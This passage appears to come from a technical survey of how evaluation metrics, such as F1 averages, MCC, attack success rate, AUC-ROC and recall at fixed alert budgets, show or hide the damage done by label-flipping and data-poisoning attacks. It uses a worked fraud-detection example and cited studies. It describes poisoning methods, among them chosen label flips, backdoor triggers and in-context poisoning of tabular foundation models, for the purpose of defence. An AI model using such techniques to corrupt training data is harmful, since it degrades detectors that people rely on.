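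Some metrics fix the number of flagged cases, which creates another dependence on the class ratio. *A mechanism-guided simulation framework for synthetic tax-risk data* measures precision among the 20% of firms with the highest scores. When the researchers resampled the test firms to raise the share of risky ones from 1% to 20%, without retraining the model, this precision rose from 0.049 to 0.810. If only 1% of firms are risky and the model flags 20%, precision can't exceed 0.05, so a precision of 0.049 means the model found about 98% of the risky firms. At the higher share, it found only 81% of them.

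Researchers can also convert precision and F1 to one agreed class ratio before comparing results. *Mind your prevalence!*, a paper on models that predict chemical properties, describes a version by Siblini and colleagues that reweights true and false positives to match a reference ratio. Opitz adds that one can estimate precision on data with a different class mix from the recalls of all classes, but can't work out new recalls from old precision scores. Readers therefore can't make the correction if a study publishes only precision or F1.

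### Averages of F1 over classes

With several classes, each class has its own precision, recall and F1, calculated by treating that class as positive and all others as negative. Researchers usually report these scores averaged over the classes, and the choice of average can determine whether an attack on a rare class is visible.

Micro-F1 is the F1 score calculated from the true positives, false positives and false negatives summed over all classes. If every case has one true label and receives one predicted label, each error is a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the predicted class. The total numbers of false positives and false negatives are then equal, so micro-precision, micro-recall and micro-F1 all equal accuracy, and reporting micro-F1 alongside accuracy adds no information.

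Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size, so it mostly reflects the common class. Opitz compares it to accuracy in this respect and finds no clear reason to prefer it, especially since an additional error can sometimes raise the score.

Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, but the name is used for two different formulas, which *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) compares. The first calculates F1 for each class and takes the mean. The second calculates a single F1 from the mean precision and mean recall over all classes.

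| Average | Clean | 30% of frauds relabelled | 40% of frauds relabelled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Micro-F1 (equal to accuracy) | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.985 |
| Macro-F1, mean of the class F1 scores | 0.862 | 0.727 | 0.497 |
| Macro-F1, F1 of the mean precision and recall | 0.864 | 0.760 | 0.497 or 0.666 |

For the clean model, the two versions of macro-F1 almost agree. After 30 flips, the mean of the F1 scores has fallen by 0.135, but the F1 of the means has fallen by only 0.104. Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of the means is never lower than the mean of the F1 scores and that the gap can approach 0.5. The gap is widest when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the opposite. Label flipping pushes a model towards this pattern because the source class keeps or gains precision as it loses recall, and its missed cases lower the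 precision of the target class. The F1 of the means is therefore especially lenient towards models attacked in this way.

The difference also affects which model ranks higher. Opitz and Burst generated 1,000 two-class datasets with a 95-to-5 class ratio and classified them at random. The highest score was about 0.56 with the F1 of the means and 0.41 with the mean of the F1 scores, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.69. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores. Readers often can't tell which version a paper used. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions where macro-F1 was the most common metric, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One team reported that it had developed its system with one macro-F1 while the organisers judged it by the other.

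The last cell of the table has two values because precision for fraud is undefined after 40 flips, when the model flags no payments. Software that calculates precision has to fill in a number. Opitz and Burst use 0, which gives 0.497. One could also argue for 1, since the model raised no false alarms, and this gives 0.666. Using 1 would also raise the mean precision over the two classes to 0.995, from 0.832 for the clean model, even though the poisoned model detects no fraud. The F1 score for fraud doesn't have this problem if the software calculates it from the counts, because 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) is 0 / 100.

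#### Working out which average a study used

Readers can sometimes infer the kind of average from the results. *WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025) tested label flipping in federated intrusion detection with 20 clients, 15% of them malicious. One of the defences it compared was Krum, which looks for the client models closest to the majority. On a dataset with eight kinds of attack traffic, the malicious clients relabelled 10% to 50% of their examples of one class. Under Krum, recall for that class was about 86% when they relabelled 10% and about 14% when they relabelled 50%, but the overall F1 only fell from 93.50% to 93.32%.

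The paper defines F1 with the two-class formula and doesn't say how it averages F1 over the eight classes. The published score is too high to be the unweighted mean of the class scores. The attacked class has a recall of 14%, so its F1 is at most 24.6%, and the mean would be at most 90.6% even if the other seven classes were perfect. The published score therefore seems to be an average dominated by the larger classes.

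A second dataset in the same study supports this reading. It has four classes, two of which each hold about a sixth of the traffic. When the malicious clients relabelled half of their source-class examples, recall for that class fell to zero under Krum and the overall F1 was 76.3%, compared with 88.9% at the lowest flip rate. This drop of about 13 points is roughly what a size-weighted score would be expected to lose when recall for a class of that size falls to zero. On the first dataset, by contrast, an almost complete loss of recall barely changed the weighted score.

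#### Macro-F1 when the classes are equal

Macro-F1 adds little information beyond accuracy when all classes have the same size. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, keeping the ten classes balanced. The researchers picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. They then trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest on these training sets. In all 18 combinations of dataset, poisoning rate and model, the drop in macro-F1 was within 0.2 points of the drop in accuracy.

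The paper concludes from the similar drops in accuracy and macro-F1 that the flips damaged the classes broadly and not just a few of them. This is probably right, since the attacker chose images from all classes, but the similarity is not good evidence for it. At a flip rate of 5%, logistic regression on MNIST lost 48 correct answers out of 2,000. Accuracy fell by 2.40 points and macro-F1 by 2.44. If all 48 errors had been images of one class misclassified as one other class, and every class had started with a precision and recall of 90%, macro-F1 would have fallen by 2.46 points. With classes of equal size, comparing the two drops therefore can't distinguish a small loss in every class from a 24-point loss of recall in one class. The recall for each of the ten classes would have settled the question.

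#### An earlier study of class ratios

In *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2023) trained a neural network on two collections of network traffic, each with benign traffic and 14 types of attack. They varied the share of malicious traffic directly, from 20% to 80% in seven steps. For each ratio, they flipped between 10% and 70% of the labels, taking the same percentage from every class and changing each one to any other label.

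With 40% of labels flipped in the first collection, the results at the two extremes were as follows.

| Malicious share | Accuracy | Mean recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 58.48% | 22.77% | 23.05% |
| 80% | 58.94% | 34.89% | 33.98% |

Mohammadian and colleagues conclude that the class ratio doesn't significantly affect the attack. This is true of accuracy, but F1 was almost 50% higher when most of the traffic was malicious. They attribute the difference to averaging across classes. With more malicious examples, the model gets worse at recognising benign traffic and better at recognising attacks, and benign traffic is only one of the 15 classes in the mean. Mean recall gives every class the same weight, although the original collection contains 2.27 million benign records and only 11 of an attack called Heartbleed.

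These figures need caution because accuracy is almost exactly the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of unflipped labels. At a malicious share of 20%, the clean model scored 97.66%, so with 60% of labels unflipped the product is 58.6%. A model unaffected by the flips would get this score if the researchers had also flipped the test labels. The paper doesn't say they did, but the match recurs at every flip rate.

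### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of the confusion matrix:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the predictions, with fraud coded as 1 and legitimate as 0. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to the true labels. In the fraud example, MCC falls from 0.727 to 0.503 after 30 flips. After 40 flips, the model flags nothing, so the formula divides by zero and MCC is undefined. Software usually sets it to 0 in this case.

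MCC falls less steeply than recall because it also depends on precision. Its square is the product of two factors. The first, Youden's J, drops from 0.796 to 0.319. The second is the share of flagged payments that are frauds plus the share of passed payments that are legitimate, minus one. It rises from 0.665 to 0.793, for the same reason that precision does, and this limits the fall in MCC to 31%, compared with 60% for J. For a rare class and a model with few false alarms, MCC is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, so it usually leads to much the same conclusion as F1.

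Opitz quotes a 2020 paper by Chicco and Jurman which concludes that all scientific communities should prefer MCC, but doesn't share that view. MCC depends on the class ratio, and an extra error can sometimes raise it. On a test set with equal classes, the clean and poisoned fraud models would score 0.812 and 0.435 instead of 0.727 and 0.503, so the attack would look considerably more damaging. However, MCC is more reliable than F1 when fraud is very rare. At a fraud share of 0.1%, MCC is still higher for the clean model, at 0.363 against 0.301, whereas F1 is higher for the poisoned one.

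### Attack success rate and the row of the source class

The metrics so far measure how well the model works, while attack success rate is the share of attacked test cases that receive the label the attacker wanted. In label flipping, the attacker doesn't change the test cases, so all test cases of the source class count as attacked. The success rate is then the source-to-target misclassification rate, the share of source-class cases that the model assigns to the target class.

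This rate and source-class recall are entries in one row of the confusion matrix, after dividing the row by the number of source-class cases. The row adds up to 1:

source-class recall + source-to-target rate + share assigned to other classes = 1.

With only two classes, every missed example is assigned to the other class, so the attack success rate is one minus recall. In the fraud example, it is 20% for the clean model, 68% after 30 flips and 100% after 40.

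This kind of success rate applies only to attacks with a target class. The label flipping in the MNIST experiments had none, because each flipped image received a random wrong label. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports success rates only for its backdoor attacks. In those, the researchers stamped a small white square onto training images and relabelled them as class 0, then stamped test images from the other nine classes. The model assigned between 96.7% and 100% of these test images to class 0, while accuracy on unstamped images never fell by more than 3.3 points.

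#### The clean model as a baseline

The clean fraud model already misses 20% of frauds, so reporting a 68% success rate after 30 flips would overstate the attack's effect. The attack raises the miss rate by 48 percentage points, which is equivalent to missing 60% of the frauds that the clean model caught.

The baseline matters even more when the attack is weak. In *SeCTIS* (Arikkat, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2024), ten organisations jointly trained a model to classify network traffic. In the strongest attack, three of them relabelled half of their VPN examples (connections through an encrypted tunnel) as non-VPN, and the final model classified 13.05% of VPN test traffic as non-VPN. Without the attack the figure was 8.86%, so the relabelling accounts for only 4.19 percentage points, less than a third of the apparent success rate.

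Arikkat and colleagues also report recall for VPN traffic, which fell from 88.42% to 84.36%. Recall and the misclassification rate together imply that 2.7% of VPN traffic went to wrong classes other than the one the attacker had chosen before the attack, and 2.6% did afterwards. Nearly all the traffic that the model stopped recognising therefore went to the attacker's chosen class. A defence that left out the organisations with the lowest-quality models restored recall to 88.35% and reduced the misclassification rate to 9.12%.

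#### Errors that land in a third class

The loss of recall doesn't always match the gain in success rate. Suppose an attacker relabels 30% of the dogs in an image collection as cats, and the clean model gives one blurry photograph of a dog a probability of 45% for dog, 40% for horse and 15% for cat. If a model learns the altered probabilities exactly, 30% of the dog probability moves to cat, which gives 31.5% for dog, 40% for horse and 28.5% for cat. The model now classifies the dog as a horse. This error lowers recall for dogs but doesn't raise the success rate, because the dog wasn't classified as a cat.

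If many photographs are like this one, the success rate can be small even though the model has lost much of its ability to recognise dogs. The success rate can also rise without any loss of recall, if the poisoned model labels as cats some dogs that the clean model took for horses. So we can't tell from Dahme's success rates alone how much of the model's ability to recognise trucks the attack destroyed.

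The names of these measures also vary. Sameera K. M. and colleagues use "target class" for the class whose examples the attacker relabels, which most work on label flipping calls the source class, so their "target class recall" is source-class recall. Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration*, judge an attack's success mainly by the drop in overall accuracy, which can be tiny when the source class is rare.

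#### When the test set contains no attacked cases

F1 can also stay the same because the test set doesn't include the cases that the attack affects. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, modified malicious Windows programs so that a malware detector would classify them as harmless. They added some of these programs to the training data of a new detector and labeled a chosen fraction of them "benign". This differs from strict label flipping because the attacker adds new examples and changes their features. For each of two datasets, the researchers trained 99 detectors, one for each combination of nine amounts of added programs and eleven fractions of wrong labels.

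They calculated F1 on the original test set, which contained no modified programs. They measured the evasion rate on a separate set of modified programs. The evasion rate is the share of these programs that the detector classified as benign, which is the attack success rate here. The following results are for the dataset sorted by malware family.

| Training data | F1 | Evasion rate |
|---|---:|---:|
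| Original | 0.9960 | 26.1% |
| 0.5% modified programs, all labelled benign | 0.9960 | 92.8% |

F1 never fell below 0.989, even when modified programs made up 20% of the training data. Wrong labels caused the rise in evasion. When the researchers added the same kind of programs with correct labels, evasion mostly fell below its original level.

F1 stayed stable here because the original test set contained no modified programs, not because large classes dominated the average, as they did in the intrusion data. No metric calculated on that test set could have measured evasion by modified programs. Even if they had made up 1% of the malware in it, the rise in evasion would have lowered recall by only about 0.7 points.

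On the second dataset, which is sorted by type of malware, 72.9% of modified programs evaded the detector before any poisoning, so poisoning could have raised the evasion rate by at most 27.1 points. The unpoisoned detector that had a near-perfect F1 on the first dataset had a recall of only 27.5% on malware from the second, which Košťál and Jureček attribute to a lack of variety in its training data.

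## AUC-ROC and the decision threshold

AUC-ROC can stay constant while a detector stops catching fraud, even if the test set contains every case that the attack affects. AUC-ROC depends only on how the model ranks the cases. Recall, precision and accuracy also depend on the decision threshold. When an attacker relabels randomly chosen frauds as legitimate, the model's scores all drop but their order stays the same, so frauds can fall below the threshold.

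### How flipped labels move the threshold

Suppose an attacker flips each positive label with probability r₊ and each negative label with probability r₋, whatever the features of the example. Take a group of cases with identical features, of which a share p is truly positive. After the attack, the group's positive labels come from the positives that kept their label, (1 − r₊)p, and from the negatives that the attacker relabelled, r₋(1 − p). A model that learns probabilities exactly then gives the group

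learned probability = (1 − r₊ − r₋) × p + r₋.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, use this relationship to work out what a model can still learn from flipped labels. If r₊ and r₋ add up to less than 1, a case with a higher clean probability still gets a higher learned probability. No pair of cases changes order, so AUC-ROC stays the same. The decisions can change, however, because the learned probability exceeds 0.5 only if

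p > (0.5 − r₋) / (1 − r₊ − r₋).

The right-hand side is the effective threshold, at which a clean model makes the same decisions as a poisoned model with a threshold of 0.5. In the fraud example, the attacker flips only fraud labels, so r₋ is zero.

| Training labels | Learned, A | Learned, B | Learned, C | Effective threshold | Recall | AUC-ROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 80% | 60% | 0.20% | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.898 |
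| 30% of frauds relabelled | 56% | 42% | 0.14% | 0.714 | 0.32 | 0.898 |
| 40% of frauds relabelled | 48% | 36% | 0.12% | 0.833 | 0 | 0.898 |

The 100 frauds and 9,900 legitimate payments form 990,000 pairs. The model scores the fraud higher in 789,824 of them and gives both payments the same score in 198,992. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 889,320 / 990,000 = 0.898. This calculation uses the group counts and the ranking of A above B and B above C, not the score values.

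If the attacker flips only positive labels, the model stops flagging a group once r₊ reaches 1 − 0.5/p. This threshold is 17% for group B and 37.5% for group A, and would be 50% for a group that consists entirely of frauds. A detector that separates the classes well can therefore tolerate many more random flips than one that relies on borderline cases.

By contrast, randomly relabelling 30 or 40 legitimate payments as fraud changes no decisions, because it only moves the effective threshold from 0.500 to 0.498.

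Even without an attack, a model can rank cases well and still make useless decisions. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a classifier for 14 kinds of finding in chest X-rays. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier never predicted 11 of them in 12,000 test studies. One of those 11 was present in 2.7% of studies and had an AUC of 0.830, but its recall was zero. *MIRROR* attributes the failure to the threshold and the size of the scores, and recommends choosing a separate threshold for each finding.

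### Restoring recall with a new threshold

Menon and colleagues prove that a developer can undo this kind of damage without knowing how many labels the attacker flipped, provided that the aim is to minimise balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. On clean data, the best threshold for this purpose is the base rate, the share of positives in the data. Flipping labels changes the base rate π by the same formula as it changes the probabilities:

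observed base rate = (1 − r₊ − r₋) × π + r₋.

A case's learned probability is therefore above the observed base rate exactly when its clean probability is above the clean base rate. The developer only has to set the threshold to the share of positive labels in the poisoned training set.

In the fraud example, the observed base rate, used here as the threshold, is 0.7% after 30 flips and 0.6% after 40. Groups A and B are far above both thresholds and group C is below them, so the model flags A and B again. Recall returns to 0.80, with the same 40 false alarms as the clean model.

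Menon and colleagues also show that balanced error is essentially the only metric whose best threshold can be found from the observed base rate alone. The best threshold for accuracy is (1 − r₊ + r₋) / 2, so the developer needs to know the flip rates to calculate it. This threshold would be 0.35 after 30 flips and 0.30 after 40, and would also recover groups A and B.

The flip rates can be estimated from the scores if some cases are certain to be positive and others certain to be negative. In that case, r₊ is one minus the highest learned probability, and r₋ is the lowest. The fraud data don't meet this condition because even group A contains legitimate payments. After 30 flips, the highest learned probability is 56%, so the estimated flip rate for fraud labels would be 44% instead of the actual 30%. The resulting threshold of about 0.28 would still recover both groups, but it could add unnecessary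 false alarms if the scores were more varied.

The base-rate threshold can also raise more alarms than a bank wants. Suppose 500 payments in group C each have a clean fraud probability of 2%, and ten of the group's 20 frauds are among them. A threshold of 1% flags all 500. Recall rises from 0.80 to 0.90, but the bank gets 490 more false alarms, and only 15% of its alerts are real frauds. Balanced accuracy still improves, from 0.898 to 0.923, because it weights missed frauds heavily.

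Menon and colleagues tested the base-rate threshold by flipping training labels at random, 100 times for each setting, and measuring the results on clean test labels. The following table shows the results for three of their datasets, without flips and with 20% of positive and 40% of negative labels flipped.

| Dataset | AUC, clean | AUC, flipped | Balanced error, clean | Balanced error, flipped |
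|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3.63% | 4.06% |
| Spambase | 0.975 | 0.951 | 6.93% | 10.52% |
| Segment | 1.000 | 0.9997 | 0.00% | 3.24% |

The losses are small for such heavy flipping, but clearly not zero. On Segment, the ranking remained almost perfect, so most of the balanced error must have come from a badly placed threshold. A threshold based on estimated flip rates misclassified only 0.31% of that dataset's test cases.

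AUC and recall therefore measure different kinds of damage. If recall falls but AUC doesn't, the model still separates the classes, and a new threshold may restore its detections. If AUC falls, the model ranks cases less accurately, and moving the threshold can't repair that. In the fraud example, reporting only AUC would hide the damage from the 40 flips, while reporting only recall would hide the fact that the bank could fix it by changing the threshold.

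### Attacks that damage the ranking

The result so far assumes that the attacker flips labels at random within each class. An attacker who uses the features to choose which labels to flip can do the same damage with fewer flips. Relabelling 12 frauds in group A and 8 in group B lowers the learned probability of fraud in both groups to exactly 50%, which is no longer above the threshold. Recall drops to zero after 20 flips instead of 40. The two groups are now tied, which lowers AUC by only 0.0003.

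Chosen flips can also damage the ranking. If the attacker relabels all 48 frauds in group B, the model learns that payments in this group are never fraudulent and ranks them below group C. AUC drops to 0.421, worse than random guessing, and recall is 0.32. With one flip fewer, group B would still rank above group C and AUC would be 0.898. The drop is sudden because there are only three groups, and AUC would fall more gradually in a model with many different scores.

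Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that label flips that depend on features preserve the order of cases if labels are most likely to flip where the classes are hardest to tell apart and the two flip rates meet some further conditions. This pattern is plausible for honest annotators, who make more mistakes on difficult cases, but an attacker has no reason to follow it.

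They also show that the base-rate threshold can fail. When the chance of a label flip varies with the features but is the same for both labels and always below one half, a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right decisions. Other thresholds do so only if the developer knows the flip rate for each case.

The online shop from the previous section has 200 legitimate payments that the model can recognise. At a threshold of 0.5, the attacker must relabel 101 of them as fraud before the model flags the shop. At the base-rate threshold, relabelling three is enough, because this raises the learned fraud probability for the shop to 1.5%, above the observed base rate of 1.03%. A bank that lowers its threshold to recover from one attack could therefore become more vulnerable to another.

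#### Small samples and simple models

A real model has to estimate probabilities from a limited number of examples. After 40 flips in the fraud example, only 60 correctly labelled frauds remain, and the other 40 count as evidence that similar payments are legitimate. Menon and colleagues (2015) give an upper limit on how much ranking quality a model loses when its probability estimates are imperfect. If flips are random within each class, their constants make this limit proportional to 1 / (1 − r₊ − r₋) for a given error in fitting the flipped labels. The factor is 1.43 at a flip rate of 30% and 1.67 at 40%. A larger factor means a weaker guarantee and doesn't predict the actual loss, but their experiments also showed more damage on smaller datasets and at higher flip rates.

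The model must also be flexible enough to represent the new probabilities. If the attacker flips 40% of positive labels and no negative ones, no group can have a learned probability above 60%. Logistic regression can't represent this ceiling, because its probabilities always approach 100% as the evidence for the positive class grows. It can only approximate the new probabilities, and the approximation may rank the cases differently. For their experiments, Menon and colleagues chose a small neural network that can represent a lower ceiling.

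Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan describe an extreme case, which they attribute to Long and Servedio, in which a linear model trained with a standard type of loss function can do no better than random guessing, even though every label was equally likely to be flipped. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* found that label flipping harmed the two linear models it tested much more than the random forest. This fits the theory, but accuracy and macro-F1 don't measure how much of the harm was to the ranking.

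The loss function, which measures the model's errors during training, can matter too. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) splits the loss on flipped labels into a multiple of the clean loss and some extra terms. If the loss function is symmetric, meaning that the losses for a score z and its opposite −z always add up to the same number, the extra terms are constant and don't affect which model is best. With other loss functions, such as the logistic loss, training on flipped labels may favour a different model.

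In the experiments, symmetric losses gave significantly better results on flipped labels than many standard losses. This is compatible with the earlier theory, which assumes that the model estimates the flipped-label probabilities well. However, the scores from symmetric losses can't be converted back into probabilities.

### AUC and decisions in recent experiments

Several recent poisoning studies measure only one of the two kinds of damage. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* reports only accuracy for its label-flipping attack. The attacker relabelled 20% of malicious rows as benign, which would raise the effective threshold from 0.5 to 0.625 for a model that learns probabilities exactly. The attack would make such a model miss only the malicious rows it had previously given a probability between 50% and 62.5%. TabPFN-2.5's high accuracy is consistent with this. TabICL's accuracy of 88.2%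 on the first dataset could mean that many attacks were borderline or that the ranking had deteriorated. Reporting both AUC and recall would have helped distinguish these explanations.

By contrast, *BCFL-DAI-PUB*, a study of credit-risk models trained by federated learning, uses changes in AUC to define both the strength of a label-flipping attack and the model's recovery from it. Its malicious clients invert all their labels, so the flips go in both directions. If they flipped only the labels of borrowers who defaulted, recall could collapse while AUC stayed constant. AUC would then show neither damage nor recovery.

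Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured both AUC and lost decisions. To make a model misclassify a target row of a table, the attacker overwrites a randomly chosen context row with an exact copy of the target row that carries the wrong label. Unlike label flipping, this also replaces the context row's features. The experiment covered 30 two-class datasets, newer versions of TabICL and TabPFN, and contexts of up to 2,400 rows.

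One such copy reversed 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions for the targeted rows and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the correct label reversed only one prediction in the whole study, so the wrong label caused the effect. On the other test rows, average AUC changed by at most 0.001.

AUC stayed stable here for a different reason than in the fraud example. The attack did move the targeted row in the ranking. For the rows that TabPFN got wrong after one copy, the average probability of the true label fell from 89% to 23%. But Alparslan calculated AUC without the targeted row, to check for side effects. Including that row would often have made little difference. In a test set with 300 positives, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers AUC by only 0.003.

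In the same experiment, one mislabelled copy of the target case reversed 98.7% of a random forest's targeted predictions but only 1.8% of a logistic regression's. With random label flips on MNIST, by contrast, the random forest was the more robust model. A flexible model can isolate scattered wrong labels, but it can also fit a wrong label placed exactly on the case it has to classify.

#### Relabelled apps

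*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) involves no attacker, but it shows how little a few relabelled examples can matter when neither class is rare. The dataset had 870,514 apps, 56.1% of which had disappeared from the store. The label records only whether an app disappeared, so it doesn't distinguish a ban from a developer withdrawing the app. The researchers used three methods to find apps with suspicious labels, reversed the labels that all three flagged, and retrained the model.

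| Labels reversed | AUC | Change in AUC | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.7941 | – | 0.7352 |
| 3,021 | 0.7935 | −0.0006 | 0.7346 |
| 11,120 | 0.7942 | +0.0001 | 0.7367 |
| 13,395 | 0.7886 | −0.0055 | 0.7333 |

Recall stayed close to 0.71 throughout. It is unsurprising that the decisions were stable, since the 3,021 flipped labels made up less than 1% of the data available for training and included apps from both classes. If the researchers had picked the same numbers at random within each class, the effective threshold would have moved only from 0.500 to 0.498. In a dataset of the same size with 1% positives, flipping 3,021 labels from positive to negative would have removed 87% of the positive labels.

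The AUC stayed stable even though the suspicious apps were unlike the others. A model trained only on those 3,021 apps, with their original labels, had an AUC of 0.252 on the test set, so it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. There were too few of these apps to affect a model trained on all the data. The test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, which could also hide an improvement. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues did not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant.

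In another part of the study, AUC and recall moved in opposite directions. When the researchers deleted 185,451 training apps whose labels disagreed with a simple model's predictions, AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.768, while recall rose from 0.704 to 0.750 and F1 rose slightly, from 0.733 to 0.738. The new model ranked apps less accurately but flagged more of them. The deletion would have seemed helpful if the researchers had measured only recall.

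### AUC-ROC or the precision-recall area

Many researchers recommend a different ranking metric for rare classes, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Researchers often estimate the area with average precision, which sums the precision at each point where recall increases, weighted by the size of the increase.

*VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying imbalanced data, makes the usual argument that AUC-ROC can be misleading when one class is rare, because the common cases may dominate it and a large improvement on the rare class may hardly change its value. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) similarly points out that when there are many negatives, even a large number of false alarms is a small false positive rate, so AUC-ROC changes little.

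The following table compares the two metrics for several attacks on the fraud detector.

| Attack | Recall at 0.5 | AUC-ROC | Average precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.80 | 0.898 | 0.578 |
| 40 random frauds relabelled | 0 | 0.898 | 0.578 |
| 20 chosen frauds relabelled | 0 | 0.898 | 0.535 |
| All 48 frauds in group B relabelled | 0.32 | 0.421 | 0.262 |
| 120 shop payments relabelled as fraud | 0.80 | 0.891 | 0.378 |

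The shop attack supports the usual advice. It puts 200 legitimate payments near the top of the ranking and multiplies the false alarms by six. Average precision falls by a third, but AUC-ROC by less than 0.01. (A clean model that recognises the shop has an AUC of 0.900, slightly above the figure in the first row, because it ranks the shop's payments last.)

But average precision can't detect the threshold shift either. Like AUC-ROC, it depends only on the order of the cases, so neither metric changes when 40 random flips reduce recall to zero. The evaluation still needs a metric that uses the actual threshold.

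*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the claim that the precision-recall area is generally better for rare classes. It proves that AUC-ROC and the precision-recall area weight mistakes differently. If a legitimate payment ranks just above a fraud, swapping the two improves AUC-ROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it improves the precision-recall area more near the top.

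With 100 frauds and 9,900 legitimate payments, swapping a fraud with the legitimate payment ranked just above it raises AUC-ROC by about 0.000001 anywhere in the ranking. Average precision rises by 0.0008 if the ninth fraud moves from rank 11 to rank 10, but by only 0.00000004, about 20,000 times less, if the 90th fraud moves from rank 5,001 to rank 5,000.

Whether this weighting is desirable depends on how people will use the model, and the rarity of the class does not settle the question. McDermott and colleagues consider it suitable when false alarms are very harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern. If missed cases are more harmful, a metric should give more weight to positives with low scores, which is the opposite of what the precision-recall area does. If nobody has yet decided how to use the model, McDermott and colleagues see no reason to value some corrections above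 others and prefer AUC-ROC.

The weighting can also disadvantage groups where positives are less common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% positives and repeatedly made the ranking change that most improved a given metric. Optimizing the precision-recall area mainly helped the group with more positives, and in one version it worsened the ranking for the other group. Optimizing AUC-ROC improved the ranking for both. Experiments on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar shares of positives, but supported the theory where the shares differed more. For poisoning, this suggests that the precision-recall area could fail to reveal an attack on a subgroup of frauds that already had low scores.

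*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) adds that the precision-recall area has no clear interpretation and depends on how common the condition is. A random ranking has an expected average precision equal to the share of positives, so a useful model can still have a low value. For the X-ray finding in *MIRROR*, the precision-recall area was 0.184, nearly seven times the 0.027 expected by chance. The guidance also rejects the argument that AUC-ROC must be too optimistic because it gives higher values than the precision-recall area for rare classes. The two metrics measure different things, so their values aren't directly comparable.

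*A comparative analysis of backdoor and label flipping attacks* used AUC-ROC to test three kinds of model on credit-card fraud. The attacks affected 5% of the fraudulent training examples and 15% of the legitimate ones. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, had the largest fall in performance under strategically chosen label flips. The fall in its precision-recall area is evidence that the flips damaged its ranking of examples. Random flips at the same rates would also lower the effective threshold from 0.500 to about 0.44 and could cause extra false alarms, which AUC-ROC doesn't measure.

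### Recall at a fixed operating point

Both areas summarise the whole ranking across all thresholds, including those nobody would use. A bank that can investigate 120 payments a day cares little how the model orders the 9,000 lowest-ranked payments. Recall at a fixed operating point measures only the part of the ranking the bank would act on.

A tester can fix this point by choosing an acceptable false positive rate. The tester sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of legitimate test payments score above it, then measures the share of frauds that also do. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), a study of wrong training labels, leaves out AUC-ROC because that metric covers false positive rates that may be irrelevant in practice. It reports balanced accuracy, average precision and recall at fixed false positive rates instead. For telescope data in which the model must separate gamma rays from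 background events, it uses rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The data's documentation identifies these rates as relevant because mistaking background for a gamma ray is the more serious error.

A fixed false-positive rate doesn't limit the bank's workload, though. At 1%, the fraud detector could raise 99 false alarms in 10,000 payments but 9,900 in a million.

The other way is to fix the number of alerts. With a budget of 120, the clean model flags groups A and B and finds 80% of the frauds. It still does so after 30 or 40 random flips, because the same 120 payments have the highest scores. If the attacker relabels every fraud in group B, recall at 120 alerts falls to 0.32. In the shop attack it falls to about 0.46, because group B shares the remaining 80 alerts with the shop's 200 payments. A threshold of 0.5 would have kept recall at 0.80 in that case, but with 200 more alerts.

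Recall at a fixed number of alerts is therefore realistic for a bank that always investigates the highest-scoring payments. It would be misleading for a bank that keeps its threshold at 0.5 after retraining, because that bank would receive no alerts after 40 flips. Recall at a fixed false positive rate would also be misleading for that bank if the tester chooses a new threshold for each model. To measure the damage to a system with a fixed threshold, the tester has to use that threshold for both the clean and the poisoned model.

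A fixed number of alerts is harder for the attacker to manipulate because setting it doesn't require labels. This protection disappears if the developer derives the number from the training labels. *VAE-Inf* flags a share of cases equal to the rare class's share of the data, so on a credit-card dataset with 0.17% fraud it flags the top 0.17%. In the clean fraud example, this rule gives 100 alerts and an expected recall of 0.68. If the attacker relabels 40 frauds and the developer counts only the remaining 60, the rule gives 60 alerts and expected recall falls to 0.44, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

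## Metrics computed on test data that are also poisoned

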